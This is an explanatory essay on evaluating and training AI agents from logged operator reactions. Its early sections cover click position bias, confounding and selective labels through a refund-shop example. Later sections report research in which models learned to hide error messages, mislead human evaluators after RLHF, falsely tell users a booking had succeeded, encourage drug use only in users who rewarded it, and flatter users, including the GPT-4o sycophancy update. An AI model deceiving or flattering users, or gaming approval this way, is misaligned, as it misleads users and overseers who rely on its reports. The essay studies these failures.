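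Hager and colleagues also prove that a model can recover position effects without exact swaps if similar items appear in different positions. The relevance tower has to give similar items similar scores, so a difference in clicks between them must come mainly from position. In simulations with a million search sessions, models that scored results by their features recovered the position effects even though the order for each query never changed, but a model that learned a separate score for every result did not.

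This wouldn't help the shop if its agent always listed full refunds first, because nothing like a full refund would ever appear second. Overlap also shrinks as the developer adds more details. Hager and colleagues give the example of five positions, three types of content and two types of device, which make 30 combinations that similar items all have to connect.

Even when the data can separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of the item itself, a model that doesn't match people's behaviour gives biased estimates. The old ranking system can add to this bias if the model's errors are concentrated on items that system tended to put first, because training then partly absorbs the errors into the position scores. Such errors can arise when the old system used information the new model doesn't have. In the simulations, the bias grew as the old ranking became less random. Weighting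 each item by the inverse of its chance of appearing where it did removed the extra bias but not the original error, and it didn't help at all when the order never varied.

### Baidu's search data

Baidu has released over 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, along with expert ratings of relevance for about 7,000 queries. Researchers can use the dataset to train a ranking on clicks and check it against the expert ratings. The dataset's creators found that four standard corrections did no better overall than no correction. But their experiments were a poor test, because every model scored worse than a random ordering.

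In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison more carefully. The table shows six language models they trained from scratch. The ranking score adds up the experts' ratings of the top ten results, with more weight for higher positions. A random ordering scores about 6.69. "One by one" means the model learned from each result separately, and "whole list" means it learned from the results of a search together.

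| Training | Correction for position | Ranking score | Error in predicting clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | None | 7.25 | 0.227 |
| One by one | Two-tower model | 7.46 | 0.218 |
| One by one | Propensity weighting | 6.30 | 0.222 |
| Whole list | None | 8.48 | – |
| Whole list | Propensity weighting | 7.45 | – |
| Whole list | Learned jointly with relevance | 7.80 | – |

Both corrections in the first group improved click prediction, but propensity weighting made the ranking worse than random. A model with no correction produced the best ranking. In another set of experiments, with smaller networks, corrections helped slightly in some cases and made no difference or hurt performance in others. BM25, a keyword-matching formula that isn't trained on clicks, outperformed every click-trained model.

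A newer method, *RewardRank* (2025), has done somewhat better. It learns from whether users clicked anything in a list, and scored 8.42 against 8.23 for an uncorrected method from the smaller-network experiments. Its score is still slightly below that of the best uncorrected language model, although the set-ups differ.

Four ways of estimating position bias all found a strong effect, so a lack of bias doesn't seem to explain the failure. But Hager and colleagues tested only corrections for position, not the affine correction for trust. They estimated the bias from changes in position that probably came from Baidu's own ranking decisions, not from random swaps as in the study by Joachims and colleagues. The test data also differed from the training data. The models learned from the ten results users saw, while the experts rated documents from the top thousand, and only 13% of the rated queries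 appeared in the training data.

Users and experts may also disagree about what is relevant. Someone who searches several times for the same purpose may click a page that looks poor to an expert who sees only one of the queries. A correction could then recover users' preferences accurately and still score badly against the experts' judgments.

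## Confounding by what the log does not record

Corrections for position work because the log records where each item appeared. Many other factors, called *confounders*, also influence both what an agent does and how its operator reacts. A developer can usually adjust for a confounder that the log records, but an unrecorded one can make the worse of two actions look better, and nothing in the log will reveal the error.

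Suppose the refund agent answers claims about damaged goods by proposing a refund or a repair. Some claims are easy because the photograph shows the damage clearly, and others are hard. The agent mostly proposes refunds for easy claims and repairs for hard ones.

| | Easy claims approved | Hard claims approved | All claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 720 of 800 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
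| Repair | 190 of 200 (95%) | 520 of 800 (65%) | 710 of 1,000 (71%) |

Clerks approve repairs more often for both kinds of claim, yet refunds have the higher overall rate. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. A causal diagram shows where it comes from. Let $U$ be the difficulty of the claim, $a$ the action and $R$ the clerk's reaction, with an arrow wherever one directly influences another:

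$$a \leftarrow U \rightarrow R, \qquad a \rightarrow R$$

The shop wants to know the strength of the arrow from $a$ to $R$, but actions and reactions also go together in the log because both depend on $U$. The raw approval rate of an action averages over the claims that happened to receive it. The shop needs an average over all claims:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = \sum_u P(u \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid a,u] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid \mathrm{do}(a)] = \sum_u P(u)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid a,u]$$

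Here $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the shop makes the agent take action $a$ whatever the claim. Half of the claims are easy, so always proposing a refund would average 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60%, or 75%, and always proposing a repair would average 80%. Inverse propensity scoring gives the same answer. An easy claim had an 80% chance of a refund and a hard one 20%, so each refund on an easy claim counts 1.25 times and each refund on a hard claim counts 5 times.

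### Without the photograph

Now suppose the shop deletes photographs after a month, and with them the only record of how hard each claim was. The log still contains 1,000 refunds with 84% approval and 1,000 repairs with 71%. Each action seems to have had a propensity of 50%, so reweighting still gives 84% and 71%. The weights average 1, as they should, so checking their average doesn't reveal the error. Ten times as much data would give the same figures with smaller margins of error. Another shop, where all claims are equally hard and clerks really do prefer refunds, could produce an identical log, so no analysis of the log could tell the two shops apart.

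Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call the assumption of no hidden confounding "fundamentally unverifiable". They cite hormone replacement therapy as a case in which it failed badly. In an observational study, women on the therapy had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease than others, but in a parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because it had dangerously raised the rate of heart disease.

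Agent developers have an advantage over medical researchers because software often chose the action. If the refund agent had recorded its probability of proposing a refund each time, 80% or 20%, the shop could weight every row correctly without the photograph. Hidden confounding is mainly a danger when developers have to estimate these probabilities afterwards or when people made some of the choices.

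### Choices that people make

Users often decide when to use an agent and which model to run. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) draw the same diagram for this situation in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, with the user's unrecorded state in place of difficulty. In coding, a difficult repository may affect both which assistant a developer chooses and whether the repair works. If developers save the most expensive model for their worst bugs, that model will have a poor record. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that without some randomisation of model choice, no log, however large, can determine the models' true values. They therefore combine logs with a small experiment.

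An operator's private knowledge doesn't always cause confounding. If a clerk overrides a refund because of a phone call the agent couldn't have known about, the call affects the clerk's reaction but not the agent's choice, so it adds noise to the estimated approval rate but no bias. The call becomes a confounder if the shop evaluates the final decisions, some of which the clerks made. Suppose the shop scores decisions by whether the customer complained. Clerks who learn by phone that a customer has already received a replacement refuse the refund, and these customers rarely complain. Refusing refunds then looks harmless even for customers who have received nothing.

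Private knowledge can also make decisions worse. To find out whether it helped bail judges, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own release decisions from the recorded information alone. The more accurate judges did better than this algorithm, while the less accurate judges did worse because what they added to the recorded information was mostly noise. They gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

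Time pressure and strictness are confounders when they vary with the agent's behaviour. Before Christmas, the shop might switch to a faster model that proposes refunds more readily, just when the clerks are too busy to read the proposals. Refunds would look more popular than they are. If a strict clerk handles all the electronics and the agent proposes repairs mainly for electronics, repairs will look unpopular. The clerk's name and the time are easy to record, and adjusting for them removes some of the bias. But a timestamp doesn't show how rushed the clerk was, and if one clerk handles every electronics claim, the log has no other clerk's reactions to those claims for comparison.

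### Outcomes that an override hides

A shop may be able to judge some decisions by what happened later instead of by the clerks' reactions. Suppose whenever it refunds a missing parcel, it claims the money back from the carrier, which then investigates whether the parcel was lost. If a clerk overrides the agent's decision to refund, nobody investigates, and the shop never finds out whether the agent was right.

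*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court sees whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released them, so the judges' choices determine which outcomes are in the data. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) considers this the core problem in evaluating an AI system that would replace or assist human decision-makers, since the data come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

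If the 1,000 proposals in the shop's imagined investigation had all been refunds for missing parcels, the carrier would have looked into the 880 that clerks approved and found 120 of them (14%) wrong, although the agent's real error rate was 20%. The agent looks better when the clerks catch more of its mistakes. If they caught every wrong refund, the carrier would find none, however bad the agent was.

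Comparing claims with similar records would solve this if clerks decided only from the record and approved at least some claims of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition is rarely reasonable, because people agree about the most obvious cases. If every clerk overrides refunds to customers who have reported six missing parcels this year, the log contains no outcomes for such customers, and reweighting cannot make up for that. If clerks also use information that the log does not record, the first condition fails, and the data may only narrow the answer to a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows this for some measures of error.

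### Strict and lenient clerks

The shop can recover some of the hidden outcomes if its clerks differ in strictness and receive similar claims. A lenient clerk approves some refunds that a strict one would override, and the carrier then investigates them. Suppose the software assigns 1,000 proposed refunds at random to each of three clerks:

| Clerk | Proposals approved | Approved refunds that were wrong |
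|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 11% |
| Average | 80% | 14% |
| Lenient | 90% | 17% |

The error rate rises by 3 percentage points for every 10 points of approval. Extending that trend to a clerk who approves everything gives an error rate of 20% for the agent, whereas pooling the three clerks' outcomes would give 14%. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated across judges in this way to estimate how many of the defendants released by the algorithm would have missed court or been arrested. They used that estimate to find that most judges' overrides made decisions worse.

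The line may not stay straight beyond 90%, where there are no data. Without assuming that it does, the shop knows only that the lenient clerk approved 153 wrong refunds and overrode 100 proposals, any number of which could have been wrong. The agent's error rate is then between 15.3% and 25.3%. Angelova and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve, and a version that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for everyone else. Both gave similar results.

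Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, *contraction*, requires no extrapolation. To compare an automated check with the strict clerk, the shop would start from the 900 refunds that the lenient clerk approved and let the check reject the 200 it rated most suspicious. That leaves 700, as many as the strict clerk approved, all with known outcomes. If fewer than 77 are wrong, the check did better than the strict clerk. The method can't evaluate a check that would approve more refunds than the lenient clerk did.

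*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out what such comparisons require:

- The clerks must make different decisions on claims with similar records.
- The assignment of claims to clerks must be unrelated to anything hidden. This fails if clerks pick their own claims from the queue.
- The clerk may affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. This is reasonable for the carrier's findings, but it fails if the shop uses the clerk's approval itself as the measure of success.

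Because of the last condition, the shop can't use differences in strictness to learn which proposals were correct if it has only the approvals. It also needs an outcome that someone other than the clerk determines.

Many methods of this kind also assume that a strict decision-maker overrides everything a lenient one would, and more. For the bail judges, that would have meant that all of them were equally good at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues found that the assumption didn't hold, because skill varied a great deal and had little to do with strictness. Their method doesn't need the assumption, but it does need plenty of data. In the example with three clerks and 3,000 proposals, chance alone could shift the estimate of 20% by nearly four percentage points either way.

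### Bounds instead of a single number

A developer who has no such comparison can ask how strong the hidden confounding would have to be to change the decision. In Kallus and Zhou's method, $\tilde e$ is the propensity as estimated from the log and $e$ is the true one, which may also depend on how the clerk would react. The developer assumes that their odds differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

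If $\Gamma$ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If it is 1.5, a claim that seems to have had a 50% chance of a refund may really have had any chance from 40% to 60%. With $W = 1/\tilde e$ for the usual weight, the correct weight lies between

$$1 + \frac{W-1}{\Gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \Gamma\,(W-1)$$

For the refunds without photographs, $W$ is 2, so with $\Gamma = 1.5$ the correct weights lie between 1.67 and 2.5. The lowest possible approval rate comes from giving the 840 approvals the smallest weight and the 160 overrides the largest, then dividing by the sum of the weights:

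$$\frac{840 \times 1.67}{840 \times 1.67 + 160 \times 2.5} = 0.78$$

Swapping the two weights gives the highest possible rate, 0.89. The same calculation for repairs and for other values of $\Gamma$ gives:

| $\Gamma$ | Approval rate if always refund | Approval rate if always repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 71% |
| 1.2 | 81% to 86% | 67% to 75% |
| 1.5 | 78% to 89% | 62% to 79% |
| 3 | 64% to 94% | 45% to 88% |

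Refunds are certain to be better only if $\Gamma$ is below about 1.46. The value needed in this example is about 2.6, because a claim on which the clerk would have overridden a repair had a 72.5% chance of getting one. The shop can't calculate the needed value without the photographs. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that no method of this kind can estimate its sensitivity parameter from observational data alone.

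Kallus and Zhou suggest using recorded factors as a guide. The shop could check how much the odds of a refund change when it ignores, say, the price of the item, and then ask whether the photograph could matter more than the price, as it obviously could for damaged goods. The answer is still a judgement, but someone who knows the work can argue about it.

The method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline. In the shop example, the baseline could be to always propose a repair. With $\Gamma = 1.2$, always proposing a refund looks better by at least 6.8 percentage points, so the shop would mistakenly switch. With $\Gamma = 1.5$, refunds could be worse by 0.8 points, so the shop would keep the baseline. Kallus and Zhou prove that if $\Gamma$ is large enough and every action had some minimum chance of being taken, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline,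 apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows. In their tests on data from the hormone therapy studies, with partly simulated outcomes, methods that ignored hidden confounding learned harmful policies, while theirs could improve on the baseline.

However, the method may reject real improvements. *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) criticises earlier algorithms for bounds wider than the assumptions require, and describes tighter ones. The tighter bounds still depend on $\Gamma$. The problem is also worse for agents that take many steps, because the uncertainty in the weights multiplies across steps. If an agent makes ten choices, each with apparent odds of 50–50, and $\Gamma$ is 1.5, the largest possible weight for the whole task is 58 times the smallest.

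### Instruments and proxies

An *instrument* changes which action the agent takes, is unrelated to the hidden factor, and affects the reaction only through that action. The random assignment of clerks was an instrument for outcomes that the carrier reports, but the shop needs a different one for clerks' reactions. Suppose the agent's main model sometimes fails and a backup takes over. The main model proposes refunds for 50% of claims. The backup proposes refunds for only 30%, because it switches the other 20% to repairs. If overall approval is 1 percentage point higher under the backup, repairs must have raised approval on the switched claims by 1 / 0.20, or 5 points. This is the true difference in the example, and the shop can find it without knowing how hard any claim was.

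But the main model may fail mostly at busy times, when clerks are in a hurry, or the backup may explain its proposals less clearly. Either would spoil the comparison, and the log might not show it. Instruments with small effects also require a lot of data. The shop would need about 14,000 claims under each model to distinguish a 1-point rise from chance.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using instrumental variables in reward models to separate people's preference for better answers from their liking for long, confident or heavily formatted ones. Such a variable would have to improve answers without changing their length, tone or layout, and is hard to find in ordinary logs.

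A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that measures the hidden factor imperfectly. Suppose the refund log has a flag for hard claims that is right 80% of the time. Adjusting for the flag as if it were the true difficulty gives 82% for refunds and 73% for repairs. The gap is smaller than before, but the order is still wrong.

Two proxies can do better than one, because the relationship between them helps show how unreliable each one is. *Proximal causal inference* uses one proxy on the side of the action and one on the side of the reaction. The first may influence the agent's choice but must not directly influence the clerk's reaction, and the agent's choice must not affect the second. The length of the customer's message might serve as the first. The time the clerk spends on the claim would not work as the second if a proposed repair takes longer to check than a refund. The proxies must also vary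 enough with the hidden factor to distinguish its levels. This condition is called *completeness*, and *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes it as a common assumption in such methods.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a medical application that used earlier clinical observations as the first proxy and current ones as the second. The method ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where simpler estimates failed. However, it is hard to know when to trust the method, because, as *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) argues, in practice nobody knows whether the available data meet its assumptions.

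### Users who write the questions they judge

In most chatbots and coding tools, the person who reacts to an answer also wrote the request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain how this confounds preference data. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions, which lead to answers full of jargon, and experts like such answers more than other people do. A reward model trained on the data may learn to score jargon highly in answers to specialised medical questions, although a patient who asks the same question would want plain language.

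To measure the effect, the researchers used a public dataset with two kinds of prompts. People had judged answers to one kind by helpfulness and answers to the other by harmlessness. An extended version added artificial labels for the opposite goal, so they could vary how closely a person's goal matched the kind of prompt that person wrote. They then trained three reward models, all of which took the person's goal as an input.

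When goal and prompt always matched in training, all three models did well on new matching cases. On cases that didn't match, such as a person who cares about helpfulness judging an answer to a harmful request, their accuracy was just under 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data contained more mismatched cases. The researchers trained the best model to keep the person's goal out of its internal representation of an answer, which discouraged it from treating the kind of prompt as a reason for the preference. This model still failed when the training data contained no mismatched cases.

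A refund shop or a coding tool could have the same problem. Suppose senior engineers give an agent difficult restructuring work and reject long explanations, while beginners ask for short scripts and like explanations. The agent may learn to explain short scripts but restructure code without comment. A beginner who needs help with a large change would then get an answer suited to a senior engineer. Adjusting for experience would work only if some beginners in the log had asked for large changes.

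The experiment also made the problem easier than it usually is, because the models were given each person's goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real systems can't observe goals directly, and suggest asking users to explain their preferences or inferring their goals from past behaviour. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, lists emotions, social norms and people's individual baselines among the hidden factors that no simple prompt can fully capture. A developer could record a user's job title, but would find it harder to record that the user was annoyed about something else when they rejected the agent's work.

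## What changes when the agent is optimised for approval

Even if the refund shop corrected perfectly for every problem described so far, it would learn only how often the clerks would approve a new policy's proposals, not how often those proposals would be correct. The approval rate also depends on how many of the policy's mistakes the clerks miss.

If $C$ is the share of a policy's proposals that are correct, its approval rate is, as before,

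$$A = s\,C + f\,(1-C)$$

The clerks' habits affect $s$ and $f$, but so does the policy, because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. Training can therefore raise $A$ through any of the three. Compare two ways in which the refund agent might change:

| | Now | More accurate agent | More convincing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are correct ($C$) | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Correct proposals approved ($s$) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
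| Wrong proposals approved ($f$) | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Approval rate ($A$) | 88% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Wrong proposals approved, per 1,000 | 120 | 60 | 270 |

Training on approval would favour the convincing agent. The correction for trust bias, which converts an approval rate into a share of correct proposals, doesn't help if the shop measured $s$ and $f$ on the old agent. With those values, the correction would put the convincing agent's share of correct proposals at (0.935 − 0.60) / 0.35, or 96%, when the true share is 70%.

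At the start, making every proposal correct would raise approval from 88% to 95%, and getting every mistake past the clerks would raise it to 96%. Because these gains are similar, training will probably move towards whichever is easier to learn. As $f$ rises, improving accuracy raises approval by less. Each extra percentage point of correct proposals adds 0.35 points of approval when $f$ is 60%, but only 0.05 when $f$ is 90%.

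An agent can raise $f$ by making different mistakes, without misleading anyone. For Beck and colleagues' participants, $f$ was 18% for mistyped or invented figures and 69% for errors about the reporting rules. If an agent's mistakes are split evenly between the two kinds, $f$ is about 44%. If training eliminates the first kind and doubles the second, $f$ rises to 69%. If 20% of the agent's work is wrong both before and after training, its approval rate rises by five percentage points.

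Noisy approval is much less dangerous when the error rates are constant. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a grader that makes mistakes at fixed rates, and finds that learning goes in the right direction if $s$ is above $f$ and reverses if it is below. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested models trained to write code against software tests that pass some wrong programs. The share of wrong programs didn't grow in any of three model families, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. A weak but fixed check can therefore be good enough, at least for a training run of that length. Human reviewers are a less stable check, because what an agent shows and tells them affects their judgement.

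An agent can take advantage of this in two ways. It can exploit what the operator can't see, for instance by leaving the carrier's record of a signature out of its summary. Or it can change what the operator believes or wants, for instance by convincing clerks that the returns policy is more generous than it is. A screen that also showed the carrier's record could solve the first problem, because clerks who saw the signature would object. Showing clerks more facts might not solve the second, because they would judge those facts by a standard that the agent had changed.

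### What the operator can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of the first problem. Let $h$ be everything that happened during a task, $G(h)$ its true value to the user and $o(h)$ the part the user observes. The user doesn't know $h$, so they judge the agent by what they think probably happened. With $B(h' \mid o)$ for the probability that they give to the history $h'$ after observing $o$, a policy's true value and its apparent value are

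$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\big[G(h)\big] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{h'} B(h' \mid o(h))\,G(h')\Big]$$

Standard training on the user's judgements looks for the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, even with unlimited data.

In their simplest example, an agent can install graphics software called CUDA, and the user sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or the agent never tried. Suppose, with invented values, that a working installation is worth 3 to the user, no attempt 0, a failure with an error message −1 and a hidden failure −2, because the user will waste time finding it. Suppose also that half of all attempts fail. If the user thinks there is a 20% chance that a log without a CUDA message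 conceals a failure, they value such a log at −0.4.

| The agent's choice | True value | Value as judged by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Don't install | 0 | −0.4 |

Training would teach this agent to hide errors. But if the user thought a hidden failure was more than 50% likely, showing errors would earn more reward. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their version of the example, the agents switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the theory predicted.

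Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the best policy, the agent looks better to the user and the user overestimates it more. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which an agent sacrifices real value to stop the user from underestimating it. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the user suspects that the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want. In the refund shop, inflation would raise $f$ and overjustification would raise $s$, perhaps by giving clerks a page of reasons to read for every refund. They prove that if a given history always produces the same observations for the user, a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ must show at least one of the two problems.

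A developer may be able to correct for the user's limited view. In small experiments that assumed the developer knew exactly what the user believed, a corrected method found the best policy in three of four cases in which standard training had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the user's choices can't show how much they mind the messages being off. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't resolve this, just as it wouldn't decide between ImplicitRM's two explanations for the same stars.

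### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured $f$ directly, before and after training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model against a reward model that imitates human ratings. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the programs, the reward imitated a hurried reviewer by running only the two easiest tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know which version of a model they were judging.

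| Task | Rise in approval | $f$ before training | $f$ after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated $f$ only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. The trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented quotations. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 on the earlier programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

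Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never received the stories. They reran the experiment with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments, though they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

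The criticism is convincing for ordinary RLHF, and the large increases in $f$ probably don't carry over to well-built training. But the flawed experiment resembles the refund agent's situation with missing parcels. A model that can't find out the right answer can't raise $C$, so it can increase its reward only by raising $s$ or $f$. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general danger, and say that training on *user* feedback has already caused the problem in a real product.

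### Simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for advice about something harmful, such as whether to try smoking. The simulation gave users who went ahead a good experience, which improved their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. In this second set-up, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, the model raised its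 ratings by changing what users did.

The most worrying result comes from therapy-like conversations in which some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as drug use, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their description and encouraged such habits only in them. Average approval would hardly show this, because if harmful encouragement raised approval among those users from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 percentage points.

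Similarly, if the agent in the refund shop can see which clerk is on duty, it could learn to send doubtful refunds to the clerk who approves everything. The shop needs the clerk's name in the log to correct for differences in strictness, but it can hide the name from the agent.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

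The users were all simulated and followed instructions on what to reward. The experiments show that agents trained this way learn to find and exploit users who reward the same things, if such users exist, but they don't show how common those users are.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. A user who holds a false belief may approve an answer because it confirms the belief, which raises $f$ for the mistakes the user shares.

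Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this worse. In the standard idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The odds of agreeing with a false belief therefore change by

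$$\frac{\text{odds after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{corrects}]}$$

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every answer that agrees earns 1 point more than every answer that corrects it. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40% with $\beta = 1$ and to 83% with $\beta = 3$. If corrections earn 1 point more instead, the rate falls to 8% and 1% respectively. When training is weak, sycophancy rises or falls depending on which kind of answer earns more on average. When training is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections earn more on average.

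Shapira and colleagues then scored answers to factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as predicted. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but it would matter for coding tools.

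Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that human preferences explain less of the sycophancy in current models than many researchers had assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, these models learned from prepared datasets, and a developer who repeatedly trains on live reactions may put much more pressure on the model.

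*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined whether people prefer answers that validate them. Its measure was how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third, and much of the preference appeared where agreement was appropriate. But for moral claims that the researchers' AI grader classified as invalid, the difference was 23.4 points among users of Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in the third dataset, whose annotators came from five countries. The datasets differ in people, topics and instructions, and it isn't clear which of these matters. Still, a developer can't assume that the bias is small in one product because it was small in another.

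### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory and introduced newer data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

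This is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to such a failure, but it doesn't show how much they contributed, because OpenAI doesn't say what the update would have done without them. The testing is more informative. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data. The live test measured $A$ very well, but the problem was in $f$. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

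Meta's test of its chatbot trained on hearts had a similar result. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a moderate weight on hearts and by 28% with a heavy weight, but Han and colleagues found that the heavily weighted version had begun to end conversations unnecessarily. Like the OpenAI testers who noticed GPT-4o's tone, they found this by looking at more than the rate that training was meant to raise.

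### When users find out

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to examine over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

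The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had occurred. Users who had acted or made value judgements against their own values rated the conversations well below average, and many expressed regret, for instance about sending a message that Claude had written. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Feedback can therefore reward harm that users don't notice, although it can also correct harm that they do.

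The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who choose to rate may also be unusual. In a separate test, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers was roughly neutral towards such behaviour on 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke it. A bias in raw ratings therefore doesn't have to reach the trained model, though the reward model didn't discourage the behaviour either.

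### Operators adapt too

Operators can change how they react to an agent. Suppose the convincing refund agent goes live, complaints come in and the clerks learn to recognise its mistakes. If $f$ falls from 90% back to 60%, the agent's approval rate drops from 93.5% to 84.5%, below the 88% of the agent it replaced. Training on the new reactions would then favour accuracy again. Lang and colleagues' theory supports this in the extreme case where users know the agent's policy exactly and reason perfectly about it, since $J_{\text{obs}}$ would then equal $J$. They consider this case unrealistic.

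It is especially unrealistic when the agent changes faster than its operators learn. Cursor can release a new Composer every five hours, while a shop may not hear about a wrong refund for weeks. Customers rarely complain about undeserved refunds, so the clerks would learn mainly about wrong refusals.

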